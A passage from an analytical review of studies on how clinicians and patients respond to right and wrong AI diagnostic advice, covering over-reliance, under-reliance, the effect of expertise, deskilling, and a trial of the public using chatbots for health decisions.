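If a GP puts the risk of cancer at 20%, sees a score of 4% and settles on 12%, the GP has moved 8 of the 16 points towards the score, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the GP ignores the score and 1 if the GP adopts it.

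According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. They report that the GPs in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022), who estimated the risk of bowel cancer with an algorithm's help, moved 54% of the way on average. This larger shift is not over-reliance in itself, because the algorithm was good at telling patients with cancer from those without, and some of the GPs knew this.

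The weight of advice can be the same for good and bad advice, so measuring over-reliance requires calculating it separately for each. When Rosbach and colleagues did this, they found that pathology staff still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly than when it was better. The weight also doesn't show whether a decision changed. The GP who moved from 20% to 12% would still refer at a 3% threshold. A GP who began at 5%, saw a score of 0.5% and gave it the same weight would end at 2.75% and might not refer.

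### Overturned decisions as a share of all decisions

According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed a simpler way to measure automation bias, which was to count "negative consultations", in which a clinician gives up a right answer for the system's wrong one. Clinicians accepted such advice at rates of 6% to 11% across several specialties. The five studies of negative consultations that Rosbach and colleagues name from that review date from 1999 to 2006, long before current image-reading software, and most of the diagnostic tasks did not involve images. Rosbach and colleagues also credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that increase is relative, clinicians who would err in 20% of cases unaided would err in about 25% after wrong advice.

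The pathology experiment gave a similar figure of 7%. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 estimates made with the AI, staff crossed that line to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38, or 7% of all 560 estimates, were from right to wrong.

This figure understates the over-reliance rate because the 560 estimates include every case in which the AI was right or the person's first answer was wrong. Over-reliance, as the two rates define it, was impossible in those cases. The over-reliance rate is 38 divided by the number of right first answers that were followed by wrong advice, which the paper does not report. If there were 200 such answers, the rate would be 19%, and if there were 100, it would be 38%.

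In the same experiment, the staff's average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI. But when their estimates crossed the 25% line with the AI, they moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one. The AI was good on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the average could improve slightly despite damaging errors near the line. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts often disagree on this task and a person who repeats it after two weeks may give a different answer without any advice.

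### Why some studies find more under-reliance

Over-reliance may not be more common than under-reliance. Cabitza and colleagues combined six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then made a final decision. The professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. In the studies for which the paper gives a figure, the AI was right about 80% of the time. It contradicted the first answer in 27% of cases, and the professionals changed to the AI's answer in only 28% of those disagreements. Accuracy improved by 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by 3.5 according to its results.

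Cabitza and colleagues report odds instead of the two rates, but the odds convert roughly to an over-reliance rate of 14% to 18% and an under-reliance rate of about 65%. The over-reliance rate is a range because the paper's text and table give different pooled figures. On either set of figures, the professionals usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, whether that answer was right or wrong. The specialists who read spinal X-rays were an exception, since they accepted most of the right advice.

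They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It averaged 28%, which they class as "poor". If a doctor and the AI both gave the right diagnosis from the start, the score counts the case as a success only if the doctor's confidence then rose. Agreement was far more common than disagreement, so the score depends heavily on changes in confidence, and a doctor who was already certain could not become more confident. A score of 28% therefore doesn't mean that the doctors relied on the AI inappropriately in the other 72% of cases.

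These results may not apply to GPs looking at skin. Most participants were judging images from their own specialty, so they had good reason to stand by their first answer. People with less skill at a task might behave differently.

### Fifty GPs, ten lesions and a fictitious AI

Micocci and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for GPs, an online survey in April and May 2020. They recruited GPs through email, social media and a WhatsApp group in London. Of the 73 who took part, 50 completed the survey correctly. Each GP saw photographs of ten skin lesions in random order, with the details a GP would normally ask about, such as the patient's age, how long the lesion had been there and whether it bled.

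For each lesion, the GPs chose a diagnosis, a management plan (urgent referral, routine referral, discharge with safety-netting, or something else) and a level of confidence. They could change their answers after seeing the fictitious AI's output. The AI was right about eight lesions, five of them everyday cases and three harder to interpret. It was wrong about the other two, labelling one melanoma as benign and one benign lesion as melanoma.

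The published percentages show only the net change in each group. A GP who moved from right to wrong and another who moved from wrong to right would cancel out. But the paper also gives the results of McNemar's test, which depends on how many people changed in each direction. With the usual small-sample correction, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b is the number who went from right to wrong and c the number who went from wrong to right. For the melanoma, the number of GPs with the right plan fell from 38 to 23, so b must exceed c by 15. The published statistic of 11.52 then fits only if 16 GPs abandoned the right plan and one adopted it. For the benign lesion that the AI called melanoma, the same reasoning gives 14 GPs who abandoned the right plan and none who adopted it. The statistics for the correctly labelled benign lesions imply that no GP gave up a right plan after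 right advice. This is enough to calculate the two rates.

| Lesion and advice | Right plan before | Right plan after | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two everyday benign lesions, correctly labelled | 62% | 84% | Under-reliance 42% (16 of 38 answers) |
| Two uncertain benign lesions, correctly labelled | 8% | 41% | Under-reliance 64% (59 of 92 answers) |
| One melanoma labelled benign | 76% | 46% | Over-reliance 42% (16 of 38 GPs) |
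| One benign lesion labelled melanoma | 32% | 4% | Over-reliance 88% (14 of 16 GPs) |

Correct AI advice could do little to improve the GPs' plans for malignant lesions, because most were already right. The GPs chose the right plan 96% of the time for the everyday cancers both before and after seeing the advice, and improved from 80% to 84% on the uncertain one. Nearly all the benefit of correct advice therefore came from better plans for harmless lesions, where a hospital would save referrals, while the harm from wrong reassurance fell on the patient with melanoma.

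The GPs were much more likely to give in to a false alarm than to false reassurance. That contradicts the idea that people defer most when a machine calls a case normal, but it fits the much greater weight that GPs place on missing a cancer. It also fits the 2022 bowel cancer study by Kostopoulou and colleagues, in which GPs were more willing to add a referral than to drop one. But this comparison used only one lesion of each kind, so the difference may be due to the particular photographs. Only 16 GPs initially had the right plan for the benign lesion, and even they may have been unsure of it.

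Some GPs who chose a wrong plan for the melanoma may have made a routine referral, which would have delayed the diagnosis but not prevented it. The paper reports only whether each plan was correct, so the number who would have sent the patient home is unknown.

On the two lesions that the AI got wrong, the GPs became less accurate after seeing its advice, but no less confident. Their average confidence was 60% before the advice and 66% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

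### The "resilient" GPs

After wrong advice from the AI, an average of 22% of GPs still had the right diagnosis and 25% had the right plan (46% for the melanoma and 4% for the benign lesion). The paper's summary reports that only 10% could correctly disagree with the AI's wrong diagnosis and only 14% could choose the right plan despite it, but those figures do not show how many GPs gave the right answer.

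The 10% and 14% are the shares of GPs whom Micocci and colleagues classed as "resilient", meaning that they scored above zero on an index borrowed from signal detection theory. The index compares how often a GP, after wrong advice, switched from a wrong answer to a right one with how often the GP switched from right to wrong. A GP who answered correctly before and after the advice for both lesions would therefore score zero and count as non-resilient, although this is the desired response to wrong advice.

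The definition also does not seem to produce the groups that the paper reports. The resilient group is reported as 14%, or seven GPs, but the test statistics imply that only one GP moved from wrong to right on either plan. Micocci and colleagues may have calculated the index differently from how they describe it, so the share of right answers is a safer guide.

This uncertainty also affects the finding that resilient GPs were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly. The association was statistically significant for both diagnosis and management, and resilience was more weakly associated with general confidence in dermatology. The resilient GPs did no worse than the others when the AI was right, so they were apparently not just rejecting all its advice. GPs who examine lesions closely are plausibly better at spotting a wrong label. But only two GPs (4% of the sample) used a dermatoscope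 every week, and the researchers compared the groups on many characteristics, which makes a chance finding more likely. GPs who own a dermatoscope probably also differ in their interest in skin disease and in how many lesions they see, so giving the instrument to other GPs might not have the same effect.

### How far to trust the GP experiment

The experiment's main weakness is that it included only one missed melanoma, which cannot represent all the melanomas that software might miss. Most of the GPs were also junior. They knew that the patients were invented and that a wrong answer could not hurt anyone, which might have made them less careful than they would be with real patients. They might also have been more careful because researchers were watching.

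The paper also contains statistical errors. For management of all the everyday lesions, it reports a statistic of 3.78 on one degree of freedom with a p-value below 0.001, but the correct p-value for that statistic is about 0.05, which is borderline significant. The statistic itself may be the misprint, since the value for benign lesions alone was 22 and malignant lesions showed no net change. For the melanoma that the AI missed, the paper reports a p-value of 0.007, but the statistic implies about 0.0007. Neither error changes the percentages of correct answers, and the effect of wrong advice is too large for these errors to explain.

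According to the author statement, the three authors from Skin Analytics only provided resources, and two of their co-authors at universities did the analysis. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the company. Its software could be sold as advice to GPs, but evidence that GPs handle advice badly might strengthen the case for using the software autonomously.

### Wrong advice in later primary care studies

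The later bowel cancer studies involved more GPs than the study by Micocci and colleagues, but did not test deliberately wrong advice. A more recent experiment, mostly with nurses, tested such advice using short cases like those seen in general practice.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel that relied on participants to report their own profession. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of invented patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

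Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations they saw, or half. They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, or 16%, including 26 cases in which they ran out of time. Fading vigilance can hardly explain the result, because the AI was wrong about half the time and participants learned after every case whether it had been right. They probably accepted the wrong advice because it was plausible and hard to check.

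The participants seemed to sense a problem with the wrong recommendations, rating their trust in them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the right ones. But they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital that only surveyed its staff about their trust in a system could therefore miss a lot of over-reliance.

But the 50% is not an over-reliance rate, because Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached the same one alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) gives an idea of how often that happens. Physicians held simulated consultations while software listened and suggested diagnoses, which only some of the physicians could see. When they could see the suggestions, the software was wrong in 51 consultations,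 and the physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, the software was wrong in 47 consultations, and the physicians made the same mistake in 19 (40%).

The physicians in the unassisted consultations never saw the software's advice, so it could not have caused their errors. The patient's story presumably pointed them and the software towards the same wrong answer. Some of the 29 errors in the assisted consultations would therefore probably have happened without the software. The difference of about 17 percentage points between the assisted and unassisted consultations is a better estimate of the advice's effect, though it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

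## How expertise changes the response to wrong advice

Two in five GPs who had the right plan for a melanoma abandoned it after wrong advice, while doctors reading images mostly from their own specialty usually kept their answers when an AI disagreed. Expertise may explain this difference, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, software and design. Giving novices and experts the same cases and the same wrong advice is a fairer test.

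### Radiologists reading mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues ran such a test in the 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier. Their 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

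| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The differences probably overstate the harm, though. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same images without one. The right suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column, which could also be why the inexperienced radiologists did almost as well there as the very experienced ones.

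In the test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. At that rate, overall accuracy is about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded to each one in the same way, the figures would be about 77% and 80%, so the gap would shrink from about 9 percentage points to about 3.

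The high error rate may have made the experienced radiologists more suspicious of the system while having little effect on the others. Someone who notices a mistake in every third or fourth case has good reason to become suspicious, and experts are more likely to notice. If the system were rarely wrong, experts would notice fewer mistakes and might behave more like novices.

Specialists can also be misled when the software fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These were omission errors by people trained for this task, but the sample was small and contained far more AI mistakes than a screening clinic would see.

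### Eardrums

A Swedish experiment is closer to general practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 GPs, 148 doctors training in general practice and 78 medical students on 21 photographs of children's eardrums. For each photograph, participants chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection, which might need antibiotics. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, this time with probabilities from a fictitious AI. These probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other three.

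The AI was wrong in 777 cases. Participants' first answer was right in 322 of these, and they abandoned it in 174 of those 322, an over-reliance rate of 54%. Some of these changes were probably just inconsistency, because participants also changed 9% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI agreed with them.

The paper doesn't give this rate for each level of experience, but it gives accuracy before and after the advice. These figures can be used to calculate the net share of right answers each group lost after wrong advice, and the net share of wrong answers it corrected after right advice.

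| Clinical experience | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Right answers lost | Accuracy where the AI was right | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% → 17% | 51% | 69% → 83% | 45% |
| 5 years or less | 40% → 24% | 40% | 64% → 81% | 47% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% → 27% | 36% | 67% → 83% | 48% |
| 11 years or more | 56% → 36% | 36% | 71% → 87% | 55% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that the most experienced physicians were not misled, because their score on an index of automation bias was below the level that indicates harm. That is hard to reconcile with the 20-percentage-point fall in their accuracy, the largest in any group. However, they started with more right answers than the students and lost a smaller share of them. The share lost better measures how a person responds to wrong advice, but patients are affected by the number of wrong diagnoses, and the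 most experienced physicians still made the fewest.

The results for wrong advice depend on only three photographs, which participants found harder than the rest even before they saw the advice. The most experienced group had 34 members, so its 20-point fall represents about 20 answers. The researchers also measured experience by years of clinical work, and a doctor can work for many years without becoming good at examining ears.

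### X-rays and autism referrals

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared how 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged the images alone, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its yes-or-no verdict with a confidence percentage. The AI was a real system that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

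When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. This is weak evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. The figures are averages across examinations, some of which only a few people read. Weighting every decision in the published counts equally gives falls of about 6 and 4 points, based on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone.

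The difference was clearer in how often people changed their minds after seeing the verdict. Students said they had done so in 33% of cases and qualified radiographers in 19%. The radiographers still gained slightly more from right advice, at 14.7 points compared with 13.0 for the students. They seem to have been more selective about which advice to accept, like the experienced physicians in the eardrum study.

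The smallest study, a preprint on autism, had the most striking result. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training and 10 trainees whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each participant read four sets of real notes, two of them with software that underlines sentences describing relevant behaviour, counts them against the official criteria and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees made the right decision in none of 4 cases and the trained clinicians in 4 of 6. When it was right, the trainees made the right decision in 11 of 16 cases and the trained clinicians in 9 of 16.

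Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the software. But there were only ten decisions with wrong advice, and if training made no difference, chance would split them this unevenly about one time in 13. The software was wrong about two children, and one of them is a poor test because the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Neither of the two trainees who saw this suggestion made the right decision, and only two of the four trained clinicians did. Without the software, only three of six participants got this child right, so some may not have read the notes closely.

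None of these three studies would be convincing alone, but their results point in the same direction as the mammography experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also cites research as showing that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong AI output. Less expert users therefore probably over-rely more, but the size of the difference varies too much between studies to safely apply any single figure to GPs.

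### What novices gain from right advice

A person who follows most advice also benefits when the advice is right. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* that people often credit AI with a levelling effect, meaning it helps novices more than experts. Novices make more mistakes on their own, so they have more to correct.

The newer experiments only partly support this. In the eardrum study, overall accuracy rose by nearly the same amount among the least experienced physicians (12 percentage points), the most experienced physicians (11) and the students (10). Qualified radiographers gained at least as much as students. The autism study was the only one in which trainees did better than trained clinicians when the advice was right, and the difference was only two decisions out of 16.

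Non-specialists can gain a lot from correct advice, however. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners. Some of the patients had a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. Doctors initially missed a subtle one 339 times. After seeing the AI's mark, they decided to order a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%), but did not act on the mark in the other 38%. CT orders rose significantly among general practitioners, trainees and specialists alike. The study included only X-rays that the AI read correctly, so it could not measure the harm of following wrong advice.

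Under-reliance of this kind may do more damage than over-reliance. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each participant checked 50 patients' head scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Participants tended to reject right advice when they were uncertain, and this reduced their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The annotations reduced under-reliance, especially in difficult cases with bleeding, and novices in particular found them useful. The average participant was 28 years old, so the study is probably weak evidence about people with decades of experience.

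The eardrum study shows how this can happen even when people follow wrong advice more than half the time. Participants abandoned 174 right answers after wrong advice but kept 746 wrong answers after right advice. The second number is larger mainly because the AI was right about 18 of the 21 photographs, which gave participants far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad. (The 746 may be too high, since the counts in the paper do not quite match its accuracy figures, but the true number would still be at least about 500.)

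So as the software gets more accurate, a larger share of the remaining mistakes comes from ignoring it. But both studies counted every mistake equally, even though a missed bleed can kill, while an eardrum wrongly called infected may lead only to unneeded antibiotics.

### Why expertise protects

An expert can usually form a firm opinion without the software. Suppose a dermatologist looks at two moles and puts the risk of cancer at 0.2% for one and 60% for the other, while a GP can't tell them apart and puts both at 10%. The software from earlier sections, with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, labels both "benign". The GP's estimate falls to 0.8% for both moles, below the 3% referral threshold, so the GP refers neither patient. The dermatologist's estimate for the second mole falls only to about 10%, so that patient still needs a biopsy.

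Reassuring the patient was the correct decision given the GP's starting estimate of 10%, so the GP in this example did not give the label too much weight. The mistake was in the estimate. More distrust of the software would not have corrected it, and would only have made the GP refer both patients, as GPs do now. Some of what experiments record as over-reliance among novices may likewise be a reasonable response to advice by people who had little other information.

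Experts are also better at noticing what the software has left out. The autism software counts sentences about behaviour, but an experienced paediatrician may notice that a child who does not respond to his name has never had a hearing test. A dermatologist knows that some melanomas have almost no pigment and that a photograph may not show how a lesion feels. The GP in the opening consultation knows the man thinks his mole has grown, but needs some knowledge of skin cancer to judge how much that should count against a "benign" label.

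Experts can also check advice more easily, but the form of the advice matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI has improved mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect. That would also explain why a mark on a chest X-ray is safer advice for a non-specialist than the word "benign", although a doctor who doesn't know what to look for at the marked spot will gain little from it.

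This protection also applies to advice from people. In an earlier experiment that the review describes, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A GP who asks a colleague about a mole instead of using the software therefore faces some of the same risk if the colleague is wrong.

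Experts may also resist wrong advice because they resist all advice. In signal detection theory, this is a bias against the software, as distinct from good discrimination, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The experienced physicians in the eardrum study showed better discrimination than students, since they lost a smaller share of their right answers and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. The trained clinicians in the autism study look more biased against the software. They did no better when it was right than when it was wrong, and Leroy and colleagues suggest that their scepticism could become excessive.

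Stubbornness may also explain why physicians scored little better with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in a trial by Goh and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use the model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

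### Physicians trained to use AI

Expertise in AI, as distinct from expertise in skin or ears, might offer its own protection against wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from a large language model. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), names the model as ChatGPT-4o.

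In *Augmentation or erosion?*, one group of physicians received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The paper reports that the physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model and had learned that such models make mistakes.

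The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The comparison group also received good advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Separating the two effects would have required a third group that worked without advice.

The trial shows that a physician can know that a model makes mistakes and still fail to recognise a particular one. Recognising it takes knowledge of the disease in question, so a GP who has taken a course on AI but cannot assess a skin lesion is still a non-expert when judging a model's advice about one.

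### Whether routine use erodes skill

If expertise protects people from wrong advice, software that weakens their expertise would gradually make its own mistakes more dangerous. Researchers have discussed this loss of ability, called deskilling, for years, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured it directly in doctors.

In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant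 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats this as a real-world demonstration that AI support reduces unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* is more cautious, with good reason. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. The mix of patients is a particular concern because, after the centres introduced AI, the study counted only patients whose doctors did not use it. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill.

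The doctors may also have changed their behaviour without losing ability. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less carefully without it, and might recover the old habit within days. Three months of records cannot show whether the decline lasts.

Even real deskilling might be acceptable if the software is always available. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A centre that used such a system for every patient could find more adenomas than before, even if its doctors became worse at finding them without it. The loss of skill would matter when the system failed or was unavailable, and when a doctor had to recognise that it was wrong.

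Unlike these specialists, who performed the task constantly and had a skill to lose, most GPs have never learned to read skin lesions well. The greater danger for GPs using skin software may be that they never will. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes this as an "inhibition to upskilling", in which trainees rely on a system's recommendations and don't build the skills that their seniors acquired by working without one. Monteith and colleagues also expect the risk to be greater for newly qualified doctors.

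Software could also teach its users. The GPs who used the bowel cancer calculator made slightly better estimates on their own in a second session, and Hedman and colleagues suggest that AI might help doctors learn to recognise ear disease. But the benefit depends on the software being right, because people also learn its mistakes. Monteith and colleagues cite evidence that users may keep following a biased system's recommendations after they stop using it.

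When GPs refer a patient, they learn from the dermatologist's letter what the lesion was, and these letters are one of the ways they learn over the years. A GP who sends a patient home because software labelled a lesion "benign" usually gets no feedback. If software cut referrals substantially, GPs might learn less about which lesions are dangerous and so be less able to catch the software's mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured this.

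### Who should have the software first

These findings support two opposite policies. One is to introduce the systems first to clinicians who already know the field, such as GPs with a special interest in skin, because they are less likely to abandon a right answer and more likely to notice and report that a system is failing. The Micocci experiment weakly supports this, because the GPs classed as resilient were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that pressure to follow a system is probably greatest where there are few specialists and many patients, and that these places are also the least equipped to detect its failures.

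The other policy is to put the software where skill is scarcest, because people there make the most mistakes without the software. Many developers and researchers, including the makers of DermaSensor, intend this use. Leroy and colleagues designed their software partly because few clinicians have expertise in autism, and Cırıl and colleagues point out that a general practitioner on a Turkish night shift may have to interpret a chest X-ray alone.

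An invented example shows why a higher over-reliance rate is not conclusive. Suppose software is right in 90% of cases and its mistakes are unrelated to its users' mistakes. A novice working alone is right in 60% of cases. When advised by the software, the novice abandons 60% of right answers after wrong advice and keeps 40% of wrong answers after right advice. An expert working alone is right in 85% of cases. The expert abandons only 30% of right answers after wrong advice, but keeps 60% of wrong answers after right advice.

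| Per 1,000 cases | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone | 600 | 850 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 216 | 54 |
| Right answers abandoned | 36 | 26 |
| Right answers with the software | 780 | 878 |

The novice over-relies at twice the expert's rate but gains a net 180 right answers, compared with 28 for the expert. The novice also corrects six mistakes for every right answer abandoned, compared with about two for the expert. These figures support giving the software to novices if every mistake matters equally. If the 36 abandoned answers were missed cancers and the 216 corrections were unnecessary referrals, the software would do more harm than good under NICE's 3% threshold, which implies that one missed cancer matters as much as about 32 unnecessary referrals. The same would be true for the expert, so choosing more expert users would not by itself make such software acceptable.

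Whether the software is worth using also depends on the alternative. In the example, a novice with the software is still less accurate than an expert without it. In a town where a dermatologist can look at a photograph the same day, giving the GP software instead would be a worse choice. In a rural practice where the nearest specialist is hours away, the choice may be between a GP with software and a GP alone, so the comparison should be between the novice's 780 right answers with the software and 600 without it.

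To decide between the policies, researchers would need a trial that randomly assigned practices to use the software or not, with enough expert and non-expert users to compare. It would have to count missed disease and unnecessary referrals separately, and follow up the patients who were sent home, since a missed melanoma may not be discovered for months. The trial would also have to use the software's real mistakes, at the rate they normally occur. In at least part of the trial, clinicians should record an opinion before seeing the advice.

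Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that novices follow half of all false "benign" labels and experts follow a quarter. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 55 false labels in each group. With the software from earlier sections, only about one mole in a thousand gets such a label, so each group would need to assess about 55,000 moles, many times more than in any experiment described here. A smaller trial could still show how many referrals each group avoids. Simulated cases with rarer and more realistic errors could show whether experts stay alert when the software is seldom wrong.

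## Patients using AI without a clinician

The experiments so far gave advice to health professionals or trainees. Patients also ask chatbots medical questions directly. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors* reports that almost three in ten people in Britain use chatbots for health advice.

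Suppose the man with the growing mole asks a chatbot about it before he books an appointment. He may describe a brown, itchy mole without mentioning that it has grown, because he doesn't know that growth matters, whereas a GP would have asked. Even with the right details, the chatbot may give a wrong answer. Or it may correctly tell him that most moles are harmless but that he should have this one examined, and he may remember only the first part. Any of these errors can stop him from booking the appointment, and no clinician sees the exchange.

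A patient using AI without a clinician has little medical judgement with which to check its answers, so one who believes a plausible wrong answer may be unlucky rather than over-reliant. But patients have evidence that nobody else has, such as how bad a pain is and whether it is getting worse. A patient who stays at home because of a reassuring answer, even as the pain becomes unbearable, is over-relying on the AI.

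Without a chatbot, a person deciding at home whether to call a doctor would probably use a search engine, ask a relative or guess. A chatbot could therefore be much less accurate than a GP and still help patients, as long as it is better than those alternatives.

### A trial with 1,298 British adults

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial of this comparison. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that people might face at home, revising each until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department (A&E) or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that each scenario should bring to mind. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache,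 which could be a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults online, in groups that resembled the UK population, and gave most of them two scenarios each. Three groups had to consult a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

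The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, an experiment they added after registering the plan. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
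|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone: chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the control group was also more likely to name a serious condition from the doctors' list of "red flags". The groups did about equally well at choosing the best course of action. Overall, participants chose it in 43% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

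The course of action matters more than the diagnosis for the trade-off between missed disease and unnecessary care, because a patient who goes to the right place doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The trial gives no evidence that chatbots made this decision worse, but with groups of 600 answers, it could easily have missed a real difference of four or five percentage points in either direction. The models affected people's decisions much less than the models' own scores would suggest.

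Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. That might mean people play down illness, but the choice of scenarios also affects the direction of errors. For example, someone whose scenario calls for an ambulance can only err towards less urgent care. GPT-4o users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

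### Where the conversations broke down

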